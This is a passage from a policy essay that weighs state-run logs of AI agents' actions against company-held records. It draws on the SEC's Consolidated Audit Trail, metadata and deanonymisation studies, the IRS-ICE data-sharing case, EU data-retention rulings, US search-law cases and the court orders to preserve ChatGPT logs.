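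A log of only agents' completed purchases would similarly miss agents that kept reserving and cancelling hotel rooms to make a hotel look full, because the evidence would be in the cancellations.

How much enforcement would suffer without the CAT is disputed. FINRA (2026), whose subsidiary earns its fees from running the system, told the SEC that the CAT supports oversight and market integrity. In congressional testimony, Better Markets (2026), a group that campaigns for tighter financial regulation, accused the SEC of "dismantling the database it uses to catch crooks". The House Financial Services Committee (2026) raised more limited forms of surveillance as an alternative in a letter to SEC chairman Paul Atkins. In April 2026, the SEC asked the public whether the CAT was necessary or whether other data would be enough.

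### What it cost and who controlled it

Under the 2016 plan, the CAT was expected to process more than 58 billion records a day. In 2024 it took in 154 trillion events, or about 610 billion per trading day, more than ten times the expected volume. The SEC had estimated annual running costs of about $55.8 million. The exchanges and FINRA first budgeted over $248 million for 2025, then cut that to about $188 million during the year and approved about $156 million for 2026.

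Even the highest of those budgets comes to less than $2 per million events at the 2024 volume, so storing and processing an entry is cheap. This excludes what brokers spend on preparing their reports. Some of the savings came from the SEC relaxing the deadlines for linking orders and the rules on reprocessing late records, storing data and keeping a search tool, which made the CAT less useful.

Brokers blamed the overruns on how the exchanges governed the CAT. Each exchange has a vote on the committee that runs the CAT, even when one company owns several exchanges. FINRA complained in October 2025 that four corporate groups held 21 of the 27 votes. Brokers have no vote, and a federal appeals court ruled in 2022 that the law allows only the exchanges and FINRA to vote on such committees.

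In *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, the brokers' trade association SIFMA argued that brokers paid most of the CAT's costs but had no say in how the operator spent the money. It added that the SEC relied heavily on the data and had no incentive to keep costs down. Putting the CAT in the SEC's budget, SIFMA said, would make the agency justify the cost to Congress.

The American Securities Association, which represents regional financial firms, challenged the SEC's order dividing the CAT's costs between exchanges and brokers. The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down the order in July 2025. The exchanges kept the CAT running on reserves they had collected under that order. In March 2026 the SEC approved a new arrangement, which lets the CAT bill brokers only until 31 March 2028, and the association challenged that too.

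A class action in Texas, *Davidson v. Atkins*, goes further and disputes the SEC's authority to order the CAT at all. In February 2026 the court agreed to keep the case on hold until mid-July. The SEC relies on general powers in the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, and a government that created an agent log the same way could face the same challenge. A statute specifically authorizing the log would give it a firmer basis.

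### The retreat from personal data

The original plan would have put names, addresses, dates of birth and social security numbers in the CAT. The SEC gave up that idea in stages:

- In March 2020 it dropped the requirement to collect individuals' social security numbers, full dates of birth and account numbers.
- In February 2025 it dropped the names, addresses and years of birth of US individuals.
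- In January 2026 it made those changes permanent, extended them to foreign individuals and companies, and let the exchanges delete the customer data they had already collected.

If an investigator sees a suspicious pattern, the CAT now supplies only the customer's code, so the investigator has to ask the broker who the customer is, by blue sheet or direct request. The government can still identify a suspect, but it no longer has a list of every investor's trades by name.

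Removing names did not end the security worries. SIFMA says it understands that regulators can download large parts of the CAT into their own systems, which gives hackers more places to attack. It wants analysts to work inside a secure environment instead. In July 2026, a leak of case files at the SEC prompted an inquiry by its inspector general. *Sensitive-data lapse at SEC intensifies calls to strip CAT* (Randall, 2026) reported that the American Securities Association saw the leak as proof that personal data poses a continuing risk. A government department that ran an agent log would need better security than a typical deployer, because one breach could expose the customers of every deployer.

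### The plan for the SEC to take over

In its April 2026 request for comments, the SEC asked whether it should own and operate the CAT itself. Atkins said in August that a standout theme in the replies was that investors and market participants wanted the agency to take more responsibility for managing and funding the CAT (Roland, 2026, *US SEC’s Consolidated Audit Trail faces overhaul, Atkins says*). He told staff to draft a rule and check whether the SEC had the resources to take over, according to his letter in Markets Media's *SEC Chair Says Fundamental Changes Should Be Made to CAT*.

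The SEC issued the proposal on 20 November. It would repeal Rule 613 and make exchanges and brokers report substantially the same data directly to the SEC or a body it chooses. Congress would fund the system (Randall, 2026, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*). The public has until 25 January 2027 to comment, so as of December 2026 the exchanges still own the CAT.

Groups with different interests support the plan. SIFMA backed it, according to Traders Magazine's *SIFMA Statement on SEC Proposal to Restructure the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026). The American Securities Association also welcomed it, though its president had called the CAT "a honeypot of sensitive investor information" open to warrantless government surveillance. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) reports that Nasdaq and Cboe, which run several exchanges, had earlier supported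 public funding but wanted all exchanges to have equal access to the data. SIFMA suggested that FINRA CAT could keep running the system, so state ownership may not mean a new operator.

Public funding may have more effect on who decides the amount charged than on who pays it. By law, the SEC charges the exchanges fees designed to recover the budget Congress gives it. The exchanges pass those fees to brokers, who pass them to their customers. This helps explain why the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation's *Comment Letter in Response to the SEC’s Consolidated Audit Trail Concept Release* could recommend public funding and say that it would not cost taxpayers more.

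The CAT's history supports one argument for state operation, which is that costs can grow with nobody clearly to blame when brokers pay, exchanges decide and a regulator uses the data. It offers little evidence that a state operator would catch more wrongdoing, because the SEC has been able to search the data all along and plans to collect much the same data after the takeover.

### What carries over to agents

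The technical lessons apply best to agent logs, which would need identifiers that link one company's entries to the next company's, and clocks that agree. The SEC's proposal would require most business clocks to be within 50 milliseconds of federal time standards, or within one second for clocks used only for manual orders. Agents ordering medicine probably would not need such precision, but an investigator would still need to know whether the patient cancelled before or after the pharmacy shipped the package.

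Securities orders are much easier to describe than agents' actions, because nearly every order has a security, a price and a quantity. An agent might negotiate a lease, answer an email or change a hospital appointment, and no single set of fields would capture all three. If a standard for trading took 14 years to put fully into practice, a general one for agents could easily be out of date before it was ready.

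The duty to report is also easier to enforce in finance. Ordinary investors reach a US exchange through a broker, which can lose its licence, so an AI agent that buys shares this way already leaves entries in the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), though they may not show that software made the decision. An agent can reach most of the internet without a comparable licensed intermediary, and one that someone runs at home has no deployer to license or fine.

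Reports from both sides help the CAT's operator spot gaps. If a broker reports sending an order and the exchange reports nothing, the operator can see that the record is incomplete. Trading firms want to drop some of the duplicate reports to save money, and the SEC has asked whether reports from one side would be accurate enough. For the medicine order, the second report would have to come from the pharmacy in country C, which may have no duty to report to a regulator in country B. Derivatives regulators face a similar problem with trades that cross borders.

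If the patient runs the agent at home and the foreign pharmacy does not report, the log will contain nothing about the order. The patient's bank may have a record of the payment and customs officers may find the parcel, but neither would necessarily show that an agent was involved. Hadfield and colleagues argued that a register helps officials see who tries to avoid it. That is plausible for the developer of a huge model, which needs a data centre and customers, but an agent on a home computer can avoid a log without anyone noticing.

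Agents missing from the log would also distort the statistics that make it attractive. Suppose deployers report 90% of agent purchases, and fraud accounts for 1% of the reported purchases and 10% of the unreported ones. The true fraud rate is then 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%, but the log would show 1%, and nobody could correct the error from the log alone.

Keeping names out would also be harder. The CAT can do without them because US brokers must identify their customers and can supply a name when the SEC asks. A deployer, however, may know only a user's email address. To make its log useful for prosecutions, a government might require everyone to prove their identity before using an agent, which would intrude on far more people than searches of the log would.

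A government could try to close these gaps by requiring banks and shops to refuse agents that do not report. This would work best for payments and for goods such as medicines, where the seller already needs a licence. Elsewhere, as with Estonia's code, a shop would struggle to tell an unreported agent from a human customer, especially if the agent used an ordinary browser and its owner's password.

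## How could the log be used for surveillance?

An official with access to the log could look up a named person and read what their agent had done, or search for everyone whose entries fit a pattern, such as all the customers of one clinic. Neither search requires the content of an order or a message. Experiments on phone, card and agent records suggest that the names of the businesses someone deals with, combined with the dates, reveal much of what the content would reveal.

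### What the entries give away

The entry for the medicine order holds a pseudonym for the patient, the pharmacy's name, the time, the price and a hash in place of the medicine. The pharmacy's name tells an official little if it sells everything from plasters to insulin, but reveals the type of medicine if it sells only fertility drugs. The price can also narrow down which medicine was ordered, since online pharmacies publish their prices and few medicines cost exactly €43.17.

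A longer run of entries is much less ambiguous. Here are six invented ones from a single person's agent over two months:

| Date | Receiving service | Action | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 January | Online pharmacy | Purchase | €14 |
| 15 January | Cancer clinic | Booking | – |
| 29 January | Cancer clinic | Booking | – |
| 3 February | Employment lawyer | Message | – |
| 10 February | Wig shop | Purchase | €260 |
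| 2 March | Debt advice charity | Message | – |

Most readers will guess that this person has cancer, is in trouble at work and is short of money. They might be wrong, because the person could be running errands for a relative, such as a mother with cancer. A full year of entries would settle many such doubts and would probably also reveal the person's religion, politics and closest friends.

Jonathan Mayer, Patrick Mutchler and John Mitchell tested this kind of guesswork on real phone records. More than 800 volunteers installed an app that copied the numbers, times and lengths of over 250,000 calls and the details of 1.2 million texts, but not their content, according to Stanford University's *Stanford computer scientists show telephone metadata can reveal surprisingly sensitive personal information* (2016). One volunteer called a cardiologist, a local drugstore and the hotline for a device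 that monitors irregular heartbeats, so the researchers inferred a heart condition. Another repeatedly called a gun dealer and a rifle maker's support line, and probably owned a semi-automatic rifle. The security company Sophos (2016) reported that a third called a hardware store, locksmiths, a hydroponics shop and a shop selling cannabis accessories within three weeks.

These are the striking cases, so we can't tell from them how often such a guess would be right about a random person. The researchers called their own data "small and unrepresentative" in a passage that the website Boing Boing (2016) quoted.

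The US National Security Agency (NSA) could examine the phone records of a suspect's contacts and of those people's contacts, which by one estimate meant about 25,000 people for each suspect. Following messages between people's agents in a log would work in much the same way. Following the log through a big online shop would be useless, because it would lead to millions of customers.

### Evidence from AI agents

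Research on agents' own records is newer, and two of the main studies seem at first to disagree.

*Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2025) examines what an internet provider could learn about the users of agents that answer questions by searching the web. The provider can see which sites an agent contacts and when, but not the pages or the question. The agents visited roughly 70 to 140 sites per request, so each request left a distinctive trail. The researchers gave a language model five trails with the questions behind them, then asked it to reconstruct the questions behind new trails.

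On one set of 20 questions, the reconstructions scored 0.77 out of 1 for matching the user's purpose, about 0.74 for the type of source needed, and 0.52 for the specific subject. An observer would therefore often learn that someone wanted to compare treatments, but would less often learn which disease the treatments were for. The model also recovered up to 19 of 32 traits of invented users from a simulated week of requests. Jeong and colleagues list state firewalls and regulators among the observers who could do this, for example to find activists.

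*How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that metadata revealed much less. The researchers invented 1,000 users and had an agent use real online tools to carry out four tasks for each of them, in travel, health, shopping and career learning. Language models then tried to guess 17 facts about each user. With no records, the models got 17.97% right from general knowledge about people. With the full record of one task, they got 26.25%. With only the names and descriptions of the tools and the order in which the agent used them, they got 14.53%, which is lower than with no records.

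The likely explanation is that the two sets of metadata differ in content. A stripped record in the second experiment might show that an agent used a map tool, but not which place it looked up. Jeong and colleagues could see every site by name. How much a government log reveals therefore depends heavily on the field for the receiving service. An entry that reads "a pharmacy" reveals far less than one that names a fertility pharmacy, although an investigator would usually want the name.

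Both studies relied on invented users for their guesses about personal traits, and real people may be less predictable or more so.

### Would it help to leave out the names?

The example entry replaces the patient's name with a pseudonym, but an official who knows a few things about the patient from other sources can still identify them.

De Montjoye, Radaelli and colleagues (2015), in *Unique in the shopping mall*, tested how easily people could be identified from three months of card payments by 1.1 million people in 10,000 shops. The data had no names or account numbers, only the shop, the day and the price. Suppose you know that Scott went to a certain bakery on 23 September and a certain restaurant on 24 September. If only one person in the data did both, that person is Scott, and you can see every other payment he made. Four shop visits picked at random were enough to single out 90%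 of people. Also knowing the rough price of each purchase raised the risk of identification by 22% on average.

Blurring the data gave only limited protection. The researchers grouped shops into clusters of 350, replaced each date with a 15-day window and rounded prices heavily. Four payments were then enough to single out fewer than 15% of people, but ten were still enough to single out more than 80%. An agent that shops every day would make ten payments in under two weeks.

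De Montjoye and other co-authors had reported a similar result in 2013. In 15 months of location records from 1.5 million phone users, four approximate places and times were enough to single out 95% of people.

Even if the operator gave each person a new pseudonym every week, their habits could still identify them. In *Interaction data are identifiable even across long periods of time*, Creţu, Monti and colleagues (2022) used the call and text records of 43,606 phone users to train a neural network to recognise people by the pattern of their contacts and their contacts' contacts. Although every pseudonym changed between one period and the next, the network identified the right person 52% of the time after a week and 24% of the time after 20 weeks. When it used only the person's direct contacts, it was right about 15% of the time.

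Finding people this way used to take skill and patience, but AI agents have made it much easier. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, gave agents the well-known puzzle of matching anonymous Netflix film ratings to named people. In the version with the fewest clues, the agents identified 79.2% of people, while an older statistical method identified 56.0%. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, had an agent identify pseudonymous users of the forum Hacker News from what they had written, which the researchers say would take a dedicated human investigator hours.

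Duan and colleagues' models, by contrast, almost never worked out a name, phone number or other exact identifier, getting 35 right out of 16,000. But those users were invented, so there were no outside records to match them against. Real patients cross borders, file tax returns and visit hospitals, and a government has records of all three, so it would rarely have fewer than four known points for a patient.

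Some guesses would also be wrong, and more often for some groups of people than others. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, collected the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages in which people described themselves, then had a language model guess each person's country, gender and age group. The model did well on country, but it misidentified half of the women as men, tended to label people who wrote fluent English as American, and never guessed the right age group for anyone aged 45 or over. It made these errors even with whole conversations, which contain much more information than an activity log would. An agency that sorted people with such a tool would reveal the traits of those who fit the model's stereotypes and draw false conclusions about the rest.

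### Does checking an agent mean knowing its user?

Some fears of surveillance concern agent identifiers and would apply even without a log. The argument is that a body certifying an agent as safe would have to inspect its model, its stored knowledge and its current task, because its behaviour depends on all three. The stored knowledge may include the user's illnesses, travel plans and love life. Strong courts and a strong press might keep such a body honest, but most people live in countries where they could not count on that. In those countries, the certifier would have a central file on everyone with an agent.

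The corresponding remedy is to require identifiers only for the agents of businesses and governments. The law would treat the information a personal agent holds as private, and investigators would need a court order to see it.

The argument is right about weak institutions, but it wrongly assumes that checking an agent requires reading its memory. The pharmacy can verify a digital signature to confirm that this is the agent the patient registered, and a permission signed by the patient to confirm that the agent may spend €50 on medicine. A laboratory can test a model for dangerous behaviour before any user has told it anything.

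Even with these checks, a model that passed every test can still place a fraudulent order if its user tells it to or a web page hijacks it. If a government insisted on certifying how each agent behaves in use, and not just the model it is built on, it would have to see the instructions, and the objection would then hold in full.

Identity checks can also create a log by accident. If a pharmacy asks a government server whether the code of a patient's agent is valid, the government learns that the agent contacted that pharmacy at that moment. Over many queries, this becomes an activity log that no legislature approved. To avoid this, the government could sign the codes in advance and publish a list of cancelled ones, so that pharmacies could check them on their own computers.

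Logging only business agents would protect individuals less than it seems to. If a pharmacy uses its own agent to answer orders, a full record of the agent's sales would include the pharmacy's customers. Lawmakers could tell the pharmacy to leave customers out of the record. A regulator could then still count wrong deliveries and trace them to the seller, but it would have to ask the pharmacy to warn the patients. Limiting the log to business agents would also let fraudsters avoid it by calling their agents personal.

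### How tax records reached immigration officers

A government may set up a log to catch unsafe medicine sales, and a later government may use it for something else. Using records for purposes other than the one that justified collecting them is called function creep. It happened recently in the US with tax records, even though they have unusually strong legal protection.

After the Watergate scandal exposed abuses of tax data under President Nixon, Congress barred the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) from sharing such data with other agencies except under strict conditions. In 2025 the IRS agreed to give addresses to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). That July it began processing requests covering up to 1.28 million people whom officials suspected of living in the country unlawfully. ICE had received 47,289 records by the time a judge blocked the policy in November, according to *IRS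 under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules* (Raymond, 2026).

The law lets investigators of crimes unrelated to tax ask for a person's address only if their request already contains one. This rule restricts access to people whom the government has already specifically identified, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Appeals Court Upholds Block on IRS-ICE Taxpayer Data Sharing Agreement*. But the IRS's procedure accepted any five- or nine-digit number in the address field, even if it was not a real ZIP code. The IRS later admitted in court that it had released addresses without verifying that ICE's requests met the legal requirements, according to Bloomberg Law's *U.S. District Court Finds IRS Violated Confidentiality Laws by Sharing Taxpayer Addresses* (2026).

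Two 2026 rulings by the same federal appeals court seem to conflict. In February, in a suit by immigrant groups, the D.C. Circuit (2026) held that the IRS must release this type of information when it receives a valid request, and declined to stop the agreement. In September, in a separate case, it upheld the November block. Judge Cornelia Pillard wrote that the IRS's practice "automates the review of millions of records without any individual review".

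The rulings are consistent because the court in February was not considering how the IRS had actually shared the data, as the Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* points out. FedScoop reported that the September ruling ended with a warning that officials face civil and criminal penalties for wilful disclosure. The block remains in place while the case continues.

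Courts did stop the sharing, which counts in favour of strong confidentiality laws, but they could not make ICE officers forget the 47,289 addresses already shared. The courts objected to how ICE made its requests, so the February ruling leaves room for the government to try again with properly made requests.

An agent log would tempt officials more than tax files do, because they could search it by behaviour. ICE had to tell the IRS whom it was looking for, but with a searchable log, officials could ask for everyone whose agent had written to an immigration lawyer. A new log might also start with weaker legal protection than tax files, which are covered by a law that Congress tightened half a century ago. But a log with pseudonyms would take an extra step to exploit, while the IRS already has every taxpayer's name and usually their address.

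A law tying the log to a single purpose would help, but agents' records rarely serve just one. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a think tank, made this point in comments to NIST, using the example of a hospital whose agent processes insurance claims. The hospital needs detailed logs to notice if an attacker hijacks the agent, but the same logs can capture patients' health information. ICLE favours limiting how people use the data over stopping firms from collecting it, because it thinks firms already log too little to keep agents secure. The tax case shows the risk in that approach, since the dispute was entirely about new uses of data that the government had collected lawfully.

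### What Europe's top court would make of it

The EU's Court of Justice has spent more than a decade on the similar question of whether governments may make phone and internet companies keep records of everyone's communications. A 2006 directive required the companies to keep such records for between six months and two years. The records covered who contacted whom, when, from where and for how long, but not the content of the communications.

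The court struck the directive down in 2014 in *Digital Rights Ireland*. It reasoned in steps:

- Storing the data interferes with privacy even if nobody ever looks at it, and official access is a further interference.
- Metadata as a whole allows very precise conclusions about people's habits, movements and relationships.
- Fighting serious crime is a legitimate aim, and the data can help.
- The directive still went beyond what was strictly necessary, because it covered practically everyone, including people with no link to crime. It also set no clear limits on access and did not require a court or independent body to approve each request.

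In *Tele2 Sverige and Watson* (2016), the court applied this reasoning to national laws. Countries could order companies to keep data about particular groups or areas linked to serious crime, but not about the whole population. In *SpaceNet* (2022), the court also rejected a 2015 German law that set much shorter retention periods of four weeks for location data and ten weeks for most other data.

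The court has allowed exceptions. Since *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), a country that faces a genuine threat to national security, present or foreseeable, may order general retention for a limited time, subject to review. The court has been less strict about IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections. In 2024 it let governments require companies to keep these addresses to fight crime in general, provided the companies store them separately enough that nobody can build a detailed picture of a person's life.

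The court case closest to a state-run log is *Privacy International* (2020). British law let ministers order telecoms companies to send bulk communications data directly to the intelligence agencies. The EU Court of Justice held that EU law forbids such general and indiscriminate transfers, even for national security. A law requiring every deployer to send every agent's actions to a ministry would have the same structure, and the entries would reveal people's purchases and appointments as well as their contacts.

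These rulings don't fit agent logs perfectly. The later ones rest largely on an EU directive about electronic communications, and many companies that offer agents may fall outside it. Judges would then have to apply the EU's data protection law and its Charter of Fundamental Rights, which the earlier reasoning also relies on. They might also be more lenient toward a medicines regulator tracing a dangerous batch than toward a police force looking for suspects.

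The EU's Court of Justice has accepted one large government database of ordinary people's activities. An EU directive requires airlines to send passenger records to national police units. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the court upheld the directive but read it narrowly. Governments may use the records only against terrorism and serious crime, and after six months they must delete those of passengers who show no sign of a connection to either. By analogy, the court might accept a log of agents' purchases of controlled drugs if the records were kept only briefly, but it would almost certainly reject a log of everything that everyone's agent does.

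### Do people behave differently when watched?

In *Digital Rights Ireland*, the court also worried that general data retention could make people feel constantly watched, which may lead them to avoid lawful activities. Lawyers call this a chilling effect, and it is plausible but hard to measure.

One of the better-known attempts to measure whether surveillance deters people from legal activity used Wikipedia. In June 2013, Edward Snowden's leaks revealed the extent of the NSA's internet surveillance. In 2016, the legal scholar Jonathon Penney reported that views of terrorism-related articles, which are legal to read, dropped abruptly after the leaks and then kept declining. Part of the decline may have had nothing to do with fear, because public interest in a subject can fade for many reasons.

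In the tax case, *CTR v IRS Opinion* (Kollar-Kotelly, 2025) granted the November block. The judge found that the Center for Taxpayer Rights, one of the groups that sued, was experiencing "a significant decline", and concluded that the policy was deterring immigrants from seeking help with their taxes. She also faulted the IRS for ignoring how far people had relied on its promise of confidentiality. These immigrants had a specific reason for fear, since an address could lead to deportation. A typical agent user has much less to lose and might not change their behavior.

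People tell chatbots a lot about themselves. Of the 1.24 million messages in Zaman and Garimella's collection, 34.5% contained personal information, and half of the users had disclosed some within the first 14% of their history. But they were writing to a company, and many may have assumed that nobody else would read their messages.

This suggests that a log would change the behaviour of the minority with the most to fear from the state, such as migrants, dissidents and people with stigmatised illnesses. They might go without an agent or run one at home. Average usage figures might not show this change.

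### Don't companies already know all this?

The best reply to these worries is that companies already hold the data. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) examined 179,057 conversations from the same four countries and found personal health information in 21.31% of them. ChatGPT also stores facts about its users in memory, and it had saved more than 95% of them without an explicit request. The patient in the running example has told the deployer, the pharmacy and probably the bank about the order, so it may seem odd to object to a regulator learning of it too.

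A central log could combine records that are otherwise split between companies. In tests by Duan and colleagues, models correctly guessed 24.24% of facts from what a single tool provider could see, 26.25% from a whole task, and 32.77% from four linked tasks in different areas of life. These averages come from somewhat different sets of records, so they show only roughly how much linking adds. They also suggest that a log would add little about someone who uses one company's assistant for everything, because that company can already link the tasks. It would add more about people who use several companies' assistants, and only the log would cover every company's customers.

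The larger difference is what the holder can do to people. A company can raise a customer's price, show them an unwelcome advert or close their account, but the customer can usually go elsewhere. A government can fine, arrest or deport people, and they can't easily switch governments. The difference is smaller if officials can order companies to hand over their records.

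## If companies keep the logs, can the state still get them?

The state can usually still get agents' records when deployers keep them, because police in most countries can order a company to hand over what it holds on a named person. If the state runs the logs itself, it can also search everyone's records at once, with almost no effort per search and without anyone outside the government knowing. This adds less in countries with few limits on official demands, such as Russia, where messaging services already have to give their users' records to the security agencies.

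### What a request involves

Suppose everyone in the medicine example is in the US, the patient's agent comes from OpenAI, and a detective suspects the patient of reselling the tablets. Under OpenAI's January 2026 policy on government requests, the detective can get account details, such as a name and email address, with a subpoena, which often doesn't need a judge's approval. To read what the patient told the agent, the detective needs a search warrant, which requires a judge to find probable cause. Both the subpoena and the warrant must specify the account, the kinds of record and the period.

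OpenAI tells the user before it discloses anything, unless the law forbids notice or notice would be dangerous or self-defeating. It may ask the police to cover its costs. If someone's life is in danger, it can hand over data without a legal order.

An activity log does not fit neatly into either account details or content. The pharmacy's name is metadata in the log entry, but it may also appear in the patient's instructions, which are content. If courts treated the log as account data, the state could subpoena a year of clinic bookings and messages to lawyers without a judge reviewing the request.

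The detective may also come too late, because OpenAI normally erases deleted chats within 30 days. To prevent this, police can ask the company to preserve an account's data for 90 days, and then for another 90, while they apply for a warrant.

| | State-run log | Log that a company keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Bulk access | Officials can search all entries by name or by pattern | Usually a few accounts per order, though some laws allow bulk orders |
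| Speed | Seconds | Days to months, or hours in an emergency |
| Cost | High to build, almost nothing per search | Staff time for every request, and sometimes a fee |
| Notice to the person | Only if the law requires it | Common, unless the law forbids it |
| Chance to object | Nobody outside government need know before the search | The company can refuse or go to court, as can a user who hears in time |
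| Trail | The operator's own record of searches | Separate records at the agency, the company and often a court |

The time and expense of each request protect privacy as well as budgets. A detective who must write a warrant application for every account will not look up a thousand people out of curiosity. Lawmakers could add some of the other protections to a state-run log. Estonia's data tracker, for example, already lets people check who has viewed their data in some state databases.

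A company can also make it easier for the state to get the logs by cooperating too readily or by selling data. US agencies have bought phone location records from data brokers without a warrant, so a law that left agents' logs with companies would need to cover sales of the logs as well as government orders to hand them over.

### How often governments ask

AI companies publish counts of the requests they receive. OpenAI received 71 in the second half of 2024. A year later OpenAI reported 309, and for the first half of 2026 OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives a total of 794:

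| Requests to OpenAI | July–December 2024 | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| For account details and other non-content data | 57 | 224 | 620 |
| For content | 13 | 75 | 146 |
| Emergency | 1 | 10 | 28 |

That is an elevenfold rise in 18 months. OpenAI gained many users in that time, and police have probably learned that chatbots hold useful evidence, but we can't tell from the counts how much each contributed to the rise.

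In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 65% of non-content requests, 83% of content requests and one of ten emergency requests. In the same period, Anthropic disclosed data for seven of 20 non-content requests and for both content requests it received. A company that disclosed nothing did not necessarily refuse the request, because it may have had no matching records.

OpenAI's disclosures in that half-year covered about 390 accounts, which is far from mass surveillance on a service with hundreds of millions of users. National security requests are harder to judge, because US law lets companies publish only broad ranges. OpenAI reported between 0 and 249 for the same six months, so there may have been none. Still, companies have reason to publish such counts to reassure their customers. If the state ran the log, the public would depend on the government to report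 how often it searched it.

### The US rule on records that someone else holds

The Fourth Amendment to the US constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and police normally need a warrant to search for evidence. But in the 1970s the Supreme Court held that people lose this protection for information they voluntarily give to a company. *United States v. Miller* (1976) concerned cheques and deposit slips at a bank, and *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) concerned the numbers someone dialled on a landline. The Court reasoned that customers take the risk that the company will pass the information on.

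Applied strictly, the third-party doctrine would leave an agent's whole log without constitutional protection, because the user lets the deployer see everything the agent does.

The Court set a limit in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police had ordered a robbery suspect's mobile carriers to hand over at least a week of his phone's location records without a warrant. The Court held that this was a search because location records reveal far more than cheques do, and because the suspect had not really chosen to share them. Every working phone produces these records, and people can hardly manage without a phone.

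The US Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) applied the same reasoning to a search that began with a place instead of a suspect. After a man robbed a credit union in Virginia, police obtained a "geofence warrant", which orders a company to say whose phones were near a crime. Google was then storing the location of many users' phones about every two minutes. The search had three steps:

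1. Google supplied records without names for 19 users who had been within 150 metres of the credit union during the hour around the robbery.
2. The police picked nine of them, and Google supplied two hours of their movements, including those outside the circle.
3. The police picked three, and Google named them. One was Okello Chatrie, whom prosecutors charged with the robbery.

The government argued that two hours of data was too little to count as a search and that Chatrie had chosen to turn on the location feature. In June 2026, the Court rejected both arguments, six to three. Even a short record can show a visit to a psychiatrist or a political rally, and officials can choose any hours from a database that covers everyone. Google had also repeatedly prompted users to turn the feature on without explaining how precise the records were or that the government might obtain them.

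The justices sent the case back to the appeals court to decide whether this warrant was valid, so geofence searches may still be possible with a sufficiently specific warrant.

If the state asked a company which users' agents ordered from a certain pharmacy last Tuesday, that would be much the same kind of search. The Court's reasons also apply fairly well to agent logs. These logs can be very revealing, and the Court compared Google's location records to emails and calendars, which people regard as their own even when a company stores them. But *Miller* still stands, so a judge might treat an agent's purchases like bank records. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result in *Chatrie* but would base protection on property, so it would matter who owns the log. His view would seem to strengthen the case for Zhang's proposal to keep the log on the user's machine.

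If a statute instead made deployers report every agent action to a state-run log, officials could search it without demanding anything from a company, and people might have to challenge the constitutionality of the reporting duty itself. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Court rejected banks' challenge to a duty to report large cash transactions. A duty to report everything agents do would be far broader, and *Chatrie* makes the outcome of a challenge hard to predict.

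Google received 982 geofence warrants in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. In July 2025 it moved users' location records from its servers to their phones, and told the Court that it can no longer answer such warrants. A deployer could do the same with its agents' logs, unless a law required it to keep them.

### The order to keep deleted ChatGPT conversations

A court may make a company keep records it planned to delete. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 for using its articles to build AI systems, and other publishers joined in. They wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence of how it used their work.

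In January 2025 the magistrate judge in charge of evidence refused to order OpenAI to preserve all its logs, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the conversations that users wanted deleted. The company's answers did not satisfy her. On 13 May she ordered it to keep all the output logs it would otherwise delete, even where a user or a privacy law required deletion (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*).

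The order applied to most ChatGPT users, including those on the free version. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) explains that the order did not cover the Enterprise and Edu versions. It also did not affect business customers whose contracts provided for "zero data retention", because OpenAI never stored their data. A law that made every deployer log its agents' actions would remove that option.

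OpenAI asked District Judge Sidney Stein to overturn the order, and he refused on 26 June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he thought it fair to infer that some users would delete conversations because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright. The duty to keep new conversations ended on 26 September 2025. In October, OpenAI still held some data from April to September, which it said only a small legal and security team could open.

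The publishers also wanted to read conversations. Wang ordered OpenAI to give them 20 million, with identifying details removed. She rejected OpenAI's offer to search the logs and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. In December, OpenAI (2025) filed a formal objection, citing a law review article on the failure of anonymisation. Stein upheld Wang's orders on 5 January 2026 and found that she had adequately weighed users' privacy, according to MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026).

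Whitford and Rubenfeld (2026) report in *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* that on 9 March Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million conversations, which had only recently come to light. The conversations dated from before OpenAI added a filter to stop ChatGPT from repeating protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that in November the parties were still waiting for a ruling that could decide the main copyright questions without a trial.

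Together, the two orders cover 108 million conversations, while OpenAI gave governments content from 84 accounts in the second half of 2025. The police normally need a suspect or a specific crime, but parties to a US lawsuit can demand anything relevant to their dispute that isn't too burdensome to produce. So a company's log can become a source of bulk data even if the government never asks for it.

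OpenAI's resistance had some effect. The company made the dispute public, took its objections to a second judge and got the court to confirm that Enterprise customers were exempt. Users who disliked the order could read about it and stop using ChatGPT for anything private. They would have no such warning if a ministry secretly kept its own log for longer.

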